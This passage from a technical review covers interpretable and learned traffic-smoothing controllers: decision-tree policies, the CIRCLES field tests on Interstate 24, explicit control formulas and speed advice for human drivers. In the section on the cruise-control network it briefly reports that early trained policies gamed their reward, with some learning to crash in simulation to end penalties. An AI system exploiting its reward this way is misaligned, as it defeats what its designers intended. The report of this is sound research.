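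Testing the gap instead of the speed is worse. A car that accelerates whenever the gap exceeds 7 m and brakes whenever it is smaller never settles behind a leader at constant speed, even without a delay. If the car starts 1 m too far back at the leader's speed, the gap swings between 6 m and 8 m every eight seconds, and any delay makes the swings grow. A test on relative speed, or a formula at the leaf that includes relative speed, can damp the swings.

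The effect on traffic depends on the oscillation's period. With the gains given earlier for the IDM at 4.82 m/s, the driver behind passes on about 19 per cent of a two-second oscillation but 71 per cent of an eight-second one. A slow limit cycle therefore disturbs the cars behind more than fast chattering, which mostly affects the passengers and the brakes.

More recent work on continuous control has returned to blending formulas. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), who address continuous control in general rather than driving, regard decision trees as too simple to capture continuous dynamics. Their method sorts a network's states into clusters, fits a linear formula for the action in each, and combines the formulas as fuzzy if-then rules, much as Ford did for cruise control. Blending removes the jumps between neighbouring rules, but the reader again has to average several formulas to find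 out what the car will do.

### Training the tree itself

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by small nudges, and a tree with hard tests gives it nothing to work with. If the threshold on the gap moves from 8.00 m to 8.01 m, almost every recorded decision stays the same, so the gradient is zero. The usual remedy is a soft test, which sends the car down both branches at once with different weights:

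$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w^\top x - b)}}$$

The vector $x$ contains all the inputs, $w$ contains their weights, $b$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is. The result $y$ is the weight of one branch, and $1-y$ is the weight of the other. A soft tree learns well, but it is hard to read because every test involves every input and every leaf contributes to the action.

Earlier methods trained a soft tree and made it crisp afterwards by keeping only the input with the largest weight in each test and following a single branch. The crisp tree is therefore a different policy from the one that was trained. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, instead made the tree crisp during training, producing what they call an Interpretable Continuous Control Tree.

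For example, a test might have two inputs, with weights of 2 and 1, and a threshold of 1. For inputs of 2 and 3, the soft version computes $2\times2+1\times3-1=6$. The crisp version drops the second input and computes $2\times2-1=3$. The result is positive, so the car takes the first branch. The crisp test is equivalent to checking whether the first input is greater than 0.5. During training, the car always acts on the crisp version, but the weights are updated using the gradient of the soft version, as if it had produced the decision. All the weights can therefore still change, and the dropped input may later replace the one the test uses.

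Each leaf holds a linear formula, which the same method limits to a chosen number of inputs, typically one to three. The car's acceleration can then vary smoothly within a leaf, though it may still jump when the car's state moves from one leaf to another.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the same trees, shows that the details of the trick matter. When the researchers replaced their selection step with a common alternative that adds random noise, the score for keeping a car in its lane fell from 459 to −561 with two inputs per leaf.

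### Trees and networks on four driving tasks

Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on two standard control problems, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and on four simulated driving tasks. One driving task is lane keeping, in which the policy steers a car along a curving lane. The other three, from the Flow software, are a single-lane ring with 22 cars, a multi-lane ring with 22 cars, and a figure eight with 14 cars. In each of these three, one car is automated. Its policy receives the position and speed of every car, and its reward rises as the average speed approaches a chosen value.

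The table gives average scores over five training runs for each driving task. Higher is better.

| Policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree, network's own drives only | −359 | 123.2 | 503 | 831 |
| Distilled tree with dataset aggregation | 395 | 121.5 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Soft tree made crisp after training | −43,526 | 68.1 | 665 | 323 |
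| Directly trained tree, fixed actions | 374 | 120.5 | 1,272 | 1,004 |
| Directly trained tree, two inputs per leaf | 459 | 121.9 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| Small network (103–221 parameters) | 475 | 121.8 | 646 | 868 |
| Medium network (407–3,266 parameters) | 468 | 121.8 | 1,240 | 1,078 |
| Large network (69,377–83,458 parameters) | 478 | 121.7 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

Making a soft tree crisp after training ruined its performance on every task. Trees that were crisp from the start came close to the best network on three tasks and beat every network on the multi-lane ring.

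The published summary puts that advantage at up to 33 per cent. This figure compares the best tree with the average of the three networks, two of which did badly on the multi-lane ring. The best tree beat the best network by about 3 per cent. The summary also says the trees have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, which is correct for the large network. But the best network on the multi-lane ring was the medium one, whose 3,266 parameters are about 16 times the 205 of the tree with two inputs per leaf. On the single-lane ring, even the smallest network, with 151 parameters, matched the tree, which had 125. The network of Wu and colleagues, which received only three readings, handled a similar ring with 28 parameters.

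The distilled trees did better than the case for direct training would suggest. They have the highest scores in the table on two of the four driving tasks, the single-lane ring and the figure eight. They also outscored the large network they imitated on every task except lane keeping. On the multi-lane ring, the network's score varied widely, so its average may be lower only because it includes some failed training runs.

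Dataset aggregation again accounted for most of the difference in scores. On the figure eight, a tree with 256 leaves fitted to the network's own drives scored 831, while one with 16 leaves and dataset aggregation scored 1,114. Dataset aggregation was unnecessary on the single-lane ring, perhaps because nearly every policy works there. All the policies in the table score between 120 and 124 on the ring, except the soft tree made crisp afterwards. Paleja and colleagues compared scores, not actions, so the results do not show how faithful the distilled trees were to the network. They also left out VIPER, which might have improved the distilled trees further.

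### Real highway layouts and robot cars

In the longer account, Paleja and colleagues added two highways with realistic lane layouts, though the traffic was still simulated. On a section of Interstate 94 in Michigan, the automated car must enter from one ramp, cross the traffic and exit by another ramp. The policy receives 19 readings and controls acceleration and lane changes. The table covers ten test drives for each policy.

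| Policy | Parameters | Score | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, one input per leaf | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, two inputs per leaf | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, one input per leaf | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, two inputs per leaf | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, one input per leaf | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
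| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The best policy is a tree with only three tests, but larger trees were not consistently safer. Going from two leaves to four doubled the number of unsafe lane changes when each formula had one input and eliminated them when each had two. Each policy was tested on only ten drives, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The large network was the only policy with a collision. Because of SUMO's failsafe, the researchers counted any deceleration above 10 m/s² as a collision. On a simulated stretch of Interstate 280 in California, trees with two inputs per leaf and either two or eight leaves scored clearly higher than all three networks.

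The trees have also controlled a very small physical vehicle. In a demonstration at the Robotarium, a robot laboratory that researchers can use remotely, a tree controlled one of 14 robot cars driving in a figure eight while a screen highlighted the tests and the leaf in use. The demonstration showed that the tree could run on real hardware in real time, but it did not compare the tree with a network.

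Trees are also easy to check. Each leaf covers a box of situations, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the leaf's linear formula reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of the box. To check whether the car could ever accelerate at more than 1 m/s² with a pedestrian within 5 m, a program goes through the leaves, keeps the part of each box where the distance is below 5 m, and computes the largest output there. The work grows in proportion to the number of tests in the tree times the number of inputs. The corresponding problem for neural networks is NP-complete, so exact checks can become impractically slow. However, the check covers only one decision at a time, and a car that never exceeds a safe acceleration can still cause a traffic jam.

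### How large a tree can people follow?

Paleja and colleagues tested readability with 34 participants. Each participant worked out a model's action by hand from given input values, using a tree, the same kind of tree written as a paragraph, and a network. They did this three times per model, for policies from either the multi-lane ring or Interstate 94. On the Interstate 94 policies, participants were more accurate and much faster with the tree than with the network, and rated the tree easier to interpret. Results for the ring were similar. The paragraph did about as well as the tree. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic helped.

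An earlier study by Silva and colleagues, which Saulières describes, also found trees more interpretable than networks. Its example is a tree for balancing a pole on a cart, not for driving.

Neither result gives a limit on tree size, because trees were compared with networks, not with trees of other sizes. The task would also be a poor way to find a limit, because working out a single action means following only one path. A balanced tree with 256 leaves needs eight comparisons per path, only twice as many as a tree with 16. As with the 34-level highway programs of Zeng and colleagues, the hard part is understanding the whole tree. To answer "when does this car brake?", people would have to find every braking leaf and combine the conditions on the path to each.

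Putting formulas at the leaves of a tree moves the difficulty of understanding it into the formulas. Paleja and colleagues give an example of a tree that lands a spacecraft. One of its eight paths applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the angular velocity is positive. The main engine is then set to 2.1 times the tilt plus 0.2, and the side engine to 9.8 times the tilt minus 0.5. At a tilt of 0.1 radians, these come to 0.41 and 0.48. The arithmetic is easy, but explaining why the coefficients are 2.1 and 9.8 requires knowledge of control engineering.

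For the spacecraft, trees with more inputs per leaf landed better. With eight leaves, the average score rose from 190 with one input per leaf to 258 with two. A score of 200 counts as a success. Adding leaves helped only slightly. On the figure eight, the tree with two inputs per leaf scored 1,089 and the tree with all inputs in each leaf scored 994, so the more readable tree also drove better. Paleja and colleagues conclude that the relationship between depth, inputs per leaf and interpretability is unclear.

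Even a small tree can be hard to understand because of its inputs. On the ring, the policy receives the position and speed of all 22 cars, so a test may ask whether the position of car 13 exceeds a threshold. Anyone can check this, but every position on a ring is equivalent, so it is hard to say what the test has to do with traffic. Any driver would understand a test on the gap to the car ahead.

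A better experiment would give people trees with 4, 16, 64 and 256 leaves and ask them to describe when the car brakes or to find a branch deliberately made dangerous. These tasks are closer to what an engineer or accident investigator would need from a tree.

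## Learned and explicit controllers on real roads and with human drivers

An explicit controller, such as FollowerStopper or one of the derived policies, is a formula that its designers can analyse before anyone drives with it. Engineers mostly find out what a trained network does by running it. This is safe in a simulator, but on a public road they need to know beforehand how the car will react when the vehicle ahead brakes hard or the radar stops detecting it. Cars have driven with both kinds of controller in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, once on the same morning.

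### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

CIRCLES, a research consortium that includes the University of California, Berkeley and Vanderbilt University, ran the test on five mornings in November 2022. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call it the largest deployment of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic up to 2023. The consortium trained 170 drivers, who drove loops on the highway between about 6:30 and 9:30. They steered the cars, and the automation controlled only the speed.

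The road has four or five lanes in each direction and carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, with stop-and-go waves most mornings. Along 4.2 miles of it, 276 cameras on tall poles film every vehicle. Software turned the video into about 600,000 trajectories each morning. The software loses vehicles under bridges and between cameras, so many trajectories are fragments, and the average one covers only 311 m.

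| Day | Main fleet | Other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | More than 80 Nissans on factory cruise control | 5 Nissans trying the learned controller |
| Tuesday 15 | None, because of bad weather | 8 Nissans trying the learned controller |
| Wednesday 16 | More than 80 Nissans with the learned controller | 10 Nissans trying changes; one Toyota with an explicit controller |
| Thursday 17 | More than 80 Nissans with the learned controller and a faulty server | 10 Nissans trying a repair; a second run of the Toyota |
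| Friday 18 | About 100 Nissans with the learned controller | None |

The learned controller was active only on the westbound side, where the morning jams form. The designers expected automated cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, so each would have 30 to 100 human drivers around it.

### The explicit controller

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, designed the controller for the Toyota, a RAV4 that accepts acceleration commands. It computes three accelerations and uses the lowest:

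$$a = \min(a_{\text{safe}},\; a_{\text{target}},\; a_{\text{MPC}})$$

The safety term keeps the car slow enough to stop behind its leader even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. Let $b$ and $b_\ell$ be the strongest possible braking of the car and the leader, $s$ the gap and $s_0$ a safety distance. The car's stopping distance, $v^2/2b$, must not exceed the gap minus $s_0$ plus the leader's stopping distance. Solving for the speed gives

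$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{2b\left(s - s_0 + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2b_\ell}\right)}$$

For illustration, if the leader travels at 10 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s², $b_\ell = 8$ m/s² and $s_0 = 5$ m, the safe speed at a gap of 30 m is 17.7 m/s, so the term does not restrict a car travelling at 10 m/s. At a gap of 8 m, the safe speed is 9.6 m/s, so the same car has to slow down.

The target term, $a_{\text{target}} = -k(v - v_{\text{target}})$, pulls the car's speed $v$ towards $v_{\text{target}}$, an estimate of how fast the traffic would move without the wave. If the car has no information from further down the road, the estimate is the leader's average speed over roughly one wave period, plus a small addition when the gap is too long. The PI with saturation controller used on the ring road worked in much the same way but averaged the car's own speed.

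The third term does the smoothing. MPC stands for model predictive control, which chooses an action by predicting what will follow. When the leader brakes, the controller assumes that it will continue to brake at the same rate $a_\ell$ until it stands still, and computes the gentlest constant braking that still preserves the safety distance:

$$a_{\text{MPC}} = -\frac{v^2/2}{s - s_0 + v_\ell^2/(2|a_\ell|)}$$

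Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s and the leader brakes at 1 m/s². With a gap of 40 m and the same $s_0$, the car behind brakes at 0.76 m/s². With a gap of 10 m it has to brake at 0.96 m/s², almost as hard as the leader. A reader can therefore calculate how much a longer gap smooths the braking, which would take an experiment if the controller were a network.

The written formula also made it possible to prove that the car cannot hit its leader, provided it starts at a safe speed and nobody cuts in dangerously. The proof assumes that the radar works, but during the experiment the radar lost the leader several times, as can happen on bends and slopes. Keeping the last reading would avoid sudden jumps, but if that reading was slow, the target speed would stay low, the car would fall further behind, and the radar might never find the leader again. Hayat and colleagues therefore let the assumed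 gap grow a little at each step while the signal is missing, so that the car speeds up and closes in.

An explicit formula is also open to checking by strangers. For trips on which a server supplies a recommended speed $v_{\text{down}}$, Hayat and colleagues explain that they keep the target within certain multiples of the leader's speed, $\alpha_0 < 1$ and $\alpha_1 > 1$, and below a reference speed. They print this as

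$$\max\bigl(\max(v_{\text{down}}, \alpha_0 v_\ell),\; \min(\alpha_1 v_\ell, v_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

With the outer maximum, the target in a jam could never fall below $\alpha_1 v_\ell$, so the car would always try to go faster than its leader and the server's advice to slow down would have no effect. The outer function should presumably be a minimum, and the car's software may well have been correct. A reader can notice this problem by working through the formula, but nobody could find a wrong number among a network's weights by reading them.

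### A network that adjusts the cruise control

According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), an overview of the test, some makes accept torque or acceleration commands, while others allow only electronic changes to their adaptive cruise control settings. The Nissans were in the second group. Jang and colleagues had already trained networks that output an acceleration, but they rebuilt the controller to run on nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

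The new controller has two outputs, which correspond to the buttons on the steering wheel. The speed setting is the cruise control's maximum speed, and the gap setting is one, two or three bars, which stand for about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds behind the car ahead. The factory system turns these settings into accelerations and keeps its usual safety functions, so the network does not control the car directly. At 10 m/s, even three bars give a gap of only about 20 m, and the network has to lower the speed setting to open a longer one.

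The designers also removed the speed of the car ahead and the distance to it from the inputs, to suit as many vehicle types as possible. The only remaining input about that car is a flag for whether there is one within about 80 m. The other inputs are the car's own speed, the current settings, a short history of speeds, accelerations or requests, and advice from a central server. One network is used below 60 mph and another above. Counting from the published list gives 34 inputs for the low-speed network and 12 for the high-speed one.

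The server's advice includes a target speed for the car's position and, for the low-speed network, for points 200, 500 and 1,000 m ahead. The advice relies partly on commercial traffic data that average all lanes over segments of 500 to 800 m and arrive about three minutes late. A wave moving at 20 km/h travels a kilometre in that time, so the server has to predict where the wave is now.

For training, Jang and colleagues used recorded drives on the same highway. In the simulator, one car replays a recorded drive, the automated car follows it, and 24 cars driven by the IDM come behind. The reward at each step is

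$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2\,(v - v_{\text{server}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4 P$$

where $E_i$ is the fuel that car $i$ is using and $P$ is 1 if the gap is too small or too large and otherwise 0. The second penalty asks the car directly to drive at the server's speed. If the trained car does so, that is hardly a discovery by the network.

Earlier versions show why the designers needed the gap penalty. The first ones saved fuel by opening huge gaps, and some learned to crash in the simulator because crashing ended the penalties. A later version, which still output acceleration, drove well but stayed at the largest distance that a hand-written gap-closing rule allowed. That rule forced the car to accelerate once the gap exceeded 120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever was longer. Extracting the rule "keep a very long gap" from this network would mostly have recovered the designers'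 own threshold.

### The code around the network

After complaints from test drivers, Jang and colleagues restricted the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. They then limited the result to between 20 and 73 mph. If the car has averaged 40 mph, for example, the network can choose only settings from 25 to 45 mph.

When the car is travelling at 15 mph or less, the speed setting is always 20 mph, whatever the network computes, because the upper limit is at most 20 mph and the last step raises anything lower to 20. In the slowest part of a wave, the car is therefore an ordinary car on cruise control with a limit of 20 mph, and the network's output affects only the number of bars. A reader can work this out from one line of hand-written code, without examining the network's weights.

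A complete rule for these cars would have to cover the server, the networks, the restriction and the factory cruise control. The researchers had only an approximate model of the cruise control, which the manufacturer designed. A rule extracted from the network alone could match all its outputs and still not let a following driver predict how hard the Nissan will brake.

The reported faults during the week also came mostly from the surrounding software. On Monday the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car stood still. On Wednesday the software mistook some eastbound stretches for westbound ones. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all because its database queries had grown too large. An explicit controller in the same cars would have had the same faults.

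### What the cameras recorded

Hayat and colleagues analysed how the Toyota passed through one wave on Wednesday, between 8:10 and 8:50, in the third lane from the left. They compared the variance of speeds among the cars behind the Toyota with that among the cars up to 1,400 m ahead. The cars ahead had already driven through the wave, and the controller could not have affected them.

| Cars behind the Toyota, up to | Change in speed variance |
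|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The published headline result, a drop by half, is correct for the first 400 to 600 m. The article's introduction gives the same figure for 1.4 km, which this table does not support. In the leftmost lane, which had no automated cars, the time-space diagram shows the same wave running through the whole stretch, so it is less likely that the wave faded by itself elsewhere.

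This test covered only one car and one wave. More than 80 Nissans with the learned controller were on the highway that morning, some assigned to the same lane, so the surrounding cars may not all have been driven by humans. The controller also switched off after close cut-ins or very hard braking by the car ahead, and it could not restart below 20 mph. When this happened in slow traffic, the researchers asked the driver to follow the commanded values by hand, with help from a colleague watching the computer. They do not report how often this happened.

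Jang and colleagues had no comparable day without automated cars against which to judge the learned controller. The only candidate was Tuesday, when the weather was rainy or worse, and traffic differs a lot between days anyway. They therefore grouped all vehicles by distance to the nearest active automated car ahead, in 50 m steps. Speeds varied less close behind an automated car than further back, and fuel use per second was lower and steadier.

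They also measured how widely the combinations of speed and acceleration spread in slow traffic on Friday between 7 and 8. The spread was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 m behind an automated car, 29 per cent smaller than the 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 m behind.

The fuel result calls for caution because vehicles near an automated car also drove more slowly on average. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it burns no less per mile, so fuel per mile would be the better measure. The data also include Thursday, when many cars had no fresh advice from the server, which may have weakened the effect.

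Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) report in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that a learned controller cut carbon dioxide emissions by 12 to 16 per cent in field data. If this figure comes from the 100-car test, it is presumably the difference in emissions between vehicles at different distances from an automated car, not a saving for the whole road.

The field data do not allow a direct comparison of the two controllers because the researchers measured different things in different conditions. One controller commanded the accelerations of a single car through a single wave, while the other adjusted the cruise control in a large fleet for three mornings.

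### The comparison in simulation

Jang and colleagues compared the learned and explicit controllers in their simulator, with 4 per cent of the cars automated. They tested six variants of the explicit controller and two versions of the server's speed advice. The table gives fuel economy in miles per gallon under each version of the advice.

| Scenario | No automated cars | Best explicit variant | Learned controller as deployed |
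|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 35.0 / 35.3 | 34.6 / 34.6 |
| Wave | 37.9 | 44.6 / 43.2 | 46.0 / 49.2 |
| Free-flowing traffic | 36.9 | 43.8 / 43.7 | 36.8 / 36.8 |

The explicit controller did slightly better at the bottleneck, and the learned one did better in the wave. The explicit controller's large apparent advantage in free-flowing traffic came from saving fuel by slowing everyone down, from an average of about 72 mph to 61, which few drivers would accept on an empty road.

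The low-speed network had the same fault. Used alone in free-flowing traffic, it reduced the average speed by 28 to 34 per cent. Instead of retraining it to drive faster, the designers wrote a one-line rule that switches to the second network above 60 mph, where that network changes very little. The combined controller performed best in the traffic wave and did no harm in free-flowing traffic.

Each result rests on very few recorded drives, so small differences mean little. The saving in the wave, up to 23 per cent less fuel per mile, is also likely to be larger than what is possible on the road as a whole. Ji and colleagues used nine weeks of rush-hour data from the same cameras to compute how much each drive could be smoothed if it covered the same distance in the same time and the gap never grew by more than a tenth of a mile (160 m). With this smoothing, passenger cars would emit 10 to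 14 per cent less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane. A real controller would probably achieve less, because the calculation uses the whole recorded drive and so has information about later traffic that a controller would lack.

Limiting the gap matters for both explicit and learned controllers. Some earlier designs need gaps of up to 320 m. Ji and colleagues point out that other drivers cut into such gaps and that impatient ones tailgate, and earlier field experiments recorded both behaviours. This gave Jang and colleagues reason to penalise overlong gaps in training. They also added a lane-changing model to their simulator to test how well the controllers handled cut-ins.

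### Reading a policy before the drive

Researchers closely examined one of the learned controllers, which was used in a smaller test in August 2021. In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a network on 772 km of recorded driving and ran it in four Toyotas on the same highway. The network took the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and returned an acceleration. They used only these three inputs partly because a network with more would be harder to verify before it went on the road.

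Because the network had three inputs, they could draw maps of its response, and these revealed a fault. At a fixed speed, there should be one gap at which the car neither accelerates nor brakes, but the map showed two, one of them far too long. Early in training, the network had learned to stay within 120 m of the car ahead, so it rarely encountered longer gaps afterwards and lost any sensible response to them. At high speed and with gaps above 150 m, the car braked slowly.

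On a real road this would have happened often. When the radar finds no leader, it reports a gap of 250 m, so the car would have slowed down on an empty road. Lichtlé and colleagues covered the region with a formula:

$$a = (1-c)\,\pi(s) + 0.75\,c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-120)/10}}$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the network's output and $h$ is the gap in metres. The network has 88 per cent of the weight at 100 m and 12 per cent at 140 m, where the car accelerates at close to 0.75 m/s². Hayat and colleagues also had to deal with the loss of the leader. They could foresee the problem from their formula, while Lichtlé and colleagues needed a picture of the network's behaviour to understand it.

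The maps also partly explain the smoothing. At speeds up to 25 m/s, the network keeps longer gaps than the IDM and brakes more gently. A second kind of map shows how much the network amplifies waves of different periods. At low speeds it damps waves with periods of up to about 40 seconds, but at higher speeds it fails to damp some short-period waves that the IDM would damp. The boundary between the damped and undamped regions has a sawtooth shape that Lichtlé and colleagues could not explain.

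On the road, the car kept roughly three seconds behind its leader, as it did when the researchers replayed the same drive in simulation. "Stay three seconds behind and brake gently" would therefore be a fair first description of this policy. But the cars never drove on the network alone, because a modified FollowerStopper was placed between the network and the car as a safety layer. The hand-written formula for long gaps also produced a clear peak in the accelerations at 0.75 m/s² when the researchers simulated the controller behind the recorded leaders.

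Lichtlé and colleagues replayed the recorded drives in simulation and estimated that the automated car was 8 per cent more fuel-efficient than an IDM car would have been, with small gains for the cars behind it. Congestion was light that day, and they call for more tests before drawing conclusions.

For the larger test, Jang and colleagues published time-space diagrams and traffic statistics but no response map. The change that allowed the controller to run in a hundred cars also made it much harder to interpret. It had 34 inputs, several of them histories, so a response map would hardly have been possible.

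One candidate for the 100-car test was a policy trained by dataset aggregation to imitate a hand-designed controller, the reverse of the usual direction of distillation. CIRCLES did not deploy it. The hand-designed controller needed live traffic data from further down the road, while the policy used only the car's own sensors. In ten simulated scenarios, the hand-designed controller saved 16.6 per cent of the energy and the policy saved 14.5 per cent.

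For highway cruise control, Yan and colleagues were too pessimistic in 2022 when they did not expect policies like theirs to transfer to real traffic soon. The four-car test had already taken place, and the 100-car test followed in November. The highway policies control one car's speed within its lane, under a safety layer and with a driver ready to brake. Yan and colleagues' own policies stop cars at junctions and hold back whole lanes, but no network in these tests decided who goes first at a crossing.

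### Speed advice for a human driver

Before the 2021 test, Lichtlé and colleagues had a passenger read out the network's desired speed while the driver tried to keep to it. This was a safety check, since the driver could ignore a dangerous speed. It also suggests a cheaper way to smooth traffic, without automated cars. Whether a person can follow a rule while driving is also a strict test of its simplicity, and a decision tree with four leaves may not pass it.

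A person cannot change speed ten times a second on request, so Sridhar and Wu proposed piecewise-constant policies, which advise one speed for a set time. In *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) explain that the policy receives the car's speed, the leader's speed and the headway, then picks one of several equally spaced speeds for the driver to hold until the next advice. Training rewards the advised car's speed, and the simulated driver follows the advice exactly.

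A driver holding an advised speed needs enough of a gap to absorb any slowing by the car ahead. If that car travels 2 m/s below the advised speed for the ten seconds the advice lasts, the gap shrinks by 20 m. Longer advice intervals are easier on the driver but need longer gaps, which make cut-ins more likely on a highway.

Hasan and colleagues found that the policy's advice jumps between speeds in ways that drivers find hard to follow, and that it doesn't account for differences in how people respond to instructions. Because the reward counts only the advised car's speed, the policy also learns to tailgate unless the designers set the highest speed it can advise close to the ideal speed.

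That last weakness affects how much of the result can be credited to training. If the highest speed on the list is already close to the ideal speed, always advising it may be nearly the best policy, and the designers chose that speed themselves. A fair comparison would be a sign that always shows this speed. On the real ring road, a trained driver saved fuel with little more than such an instruction.

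To address the weaknesses, Hasan and colleagues kept the piecewise-constant policy and added a learned correction, called a residual policy. They changed the reward to include the headway and to favour advice that is easier to follow. They also trained with simulated drivers who follow instructions imperfectly. Another network infers a trait of each driver from their driving, and the correction depends on this trait, so two drivers in the same traffic can receive different advice.

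Sixteen people tried the system in a driving simulator. On a score that combines speed with how much it varies, the new policies did up to 40 per cent better than the baselines with these drivers, and up to 20 per cent better with simulated drivers. A simulator test this small cannot show whether commuters would follow such advice every morning while others cut in ahead of them.

The advice is easy to follow because it is a single number, but the rule that produces the number is harder to read than before, since it now contains a base policy, a correction and an estimate of the driver's character. The participants could follow each instruction without being able to predict the next one. In a stricter test, the researchers could switch off the display and give drivers a sentence instead, such as "drive at the average speed of the car in front over the last minute". The sentence would be a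 usable substitute for the policy if traffic stayed as smooth as with the advice, and any loss of smoothness would measure the effect of what the sentence leaves out.

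## Whether a simple rule that performs well explains the network

A sentence that keeps traffic as smooth as a network's advice is a usable substitute for the network. It is tempting to go further and treat the sentence as a statement of what the network has learned. For the single ring road, the argument would run like this:

1. The trained network brings its car to a constant speed, and the waves fade.
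2. A rule written from that behaviour, "hold one tuned speed", gives almost the same average speed.
3. So the network works by holding one tuned speed.

Yan and colleagues describe their rules as "inspired by" the learned behaviour and compare only the scores. They do not claim that the rules explain the network, but anyone who sees the rule next to the network's time-space diagram is likely to draw that conclusion.

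The conclusion that the network "works by" the rule may mean only that both choose the same actions in the traffic the car usually meets. It may also mean that they would do so in any traffic, including an emergency, or that the network's weights carry out the same calculation as the rule. Agreement in the usual traffic is enough to describe an ordinary trip, but predicting how the car will respond to something new requires agreement in any traffic.

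### A constant speed is the outcome, not the method

Every controller that removes the waves from a single-lane ring ends up at a constant speed, because traffic without waves moves steadily. FollowerStopper, PI with saturation and the small network of Wu and colleagues choose their speeds in different ways, but when they succeed, all three produce a straight line on a time-space diagram. The line is good evidence that the policy worked, but it reveals little about how. The minutes before the line straightens are more informative, because the car is still in a wave and has to react to the traffic around it.

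Observers also tend to find what they already know. Yan and colleagues recognised several standard devices of traffic engineering, but their derived rule omits the flickering turn signal, which has no counterpart in that field. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warn in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a study of game-playing networks, that researchers' expectations strongly bias which concepts they believe a network has learned.

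A blind comparison would be an easy check. Several people could describe unlabelled videos, some showing the network driving and others showing FollowerStopper set to a suitable speed. If they describe both in the same words, that description cannot be evidence for one mechanism over the other.

### What a tie in the scores is worth

A tie supports the rule only to the extent that other policies would have failed to tie. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the network holds a fixed speed. If it does, the rule will match its score. If it doesn't, the rule may well match it anyway, say four times out of five, because so many policies reach nearly the best speed on a single lane. After seeing the tie, the engineer should raise the estimate from 20 per cent to

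$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.8}\approx 24\%$$

On a harder road, where perhaps one in ten alternatives would have matched the score, the same tie would raise the estimate to 71 per cent. A short rule matches the network's score most easily on the ring, so a match there is the weakest evidence that the rule explains the network.

When a simple rule performs clearly worse than the network, as the fixed timetable did at the intersection, the result can be more informative than when a rule performs well, although the losing rule may still be a crude version of the right idea.

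Measurements confirm that a rule's score can be a poor guide to how often it agrees with the network. In the traffic-signal study of Xie and colleagues, the formulas with the shortest travel times chose the same phase as the network in only 55 per cent of decisions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found a similar mismatch in two Atari video games. They compressed each screen into 16 numbers, located points on the borders between the network's actions, and fitted simple models to the network's action at each point. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, one fitted model agreed with its network 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly. In *Road Runner*, a decision tree agreed with its network only 54.7 per cent of the time but scored higher than the network.

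A rule can also match the network's performance while using information the network never had, such as the circumference of the ring. The network cannot literally be following that rule, although it may reach the same speed in another way.

### Identical behaviour from different networks

A rule that always chose the same action as the network might still arrive at that action differently. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) examined this possibility in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* by comparing networks with each other. They computed an optimal policy for a simulated task, recorded its action in every state, and trained several networks to copy it, each from different random starting weights. A verification program then worked through every state that each network could reach and the probabilities of moving between those states. Some networks behaved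 identically in all the states they could reach but differed in which inputs affected their output most.

Such differences matter once conditions change. When Gross and colleagues altered the environment, a combination of these networks performed better than the individual networks. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) reports a related problem, that equally good models for predicting actions in driving scenes yield different explanations. It recommends asking what a good model could base a prediction on, and looking for the features that most good models rely on.

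Yan and colleagues saw no significant variation in behaviour between training runs, so what they described is less likely to be peculiar to one run. But the result of Gross and colleagues shows that similar behaviour is not enough to determine whether the runs produced the same calculation.

Many uses of a rule don't require knowing whether it explains the network. If a network has no memory and a rule gives the same acceleration for every combination of its inputs, the rule predicts everything the network can do. The network's inner calculation would then matter mainly to someone who wants to retrain it or add an input. However, researchers usually compare the rule and the network on only a small part of those combinations, so their agreement on the rest is untested.

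### The car ahead brakes to a stop

A comparison in steady traffic can miss a lot. In one example, 22 cars circulate on a ring at 4 m/s. With SUMO's default settings, each simulated driver keeps a 6.5 m gap at that speed, so the ring is 253 m long. One automated car follows the rule "hold 4 m/s".

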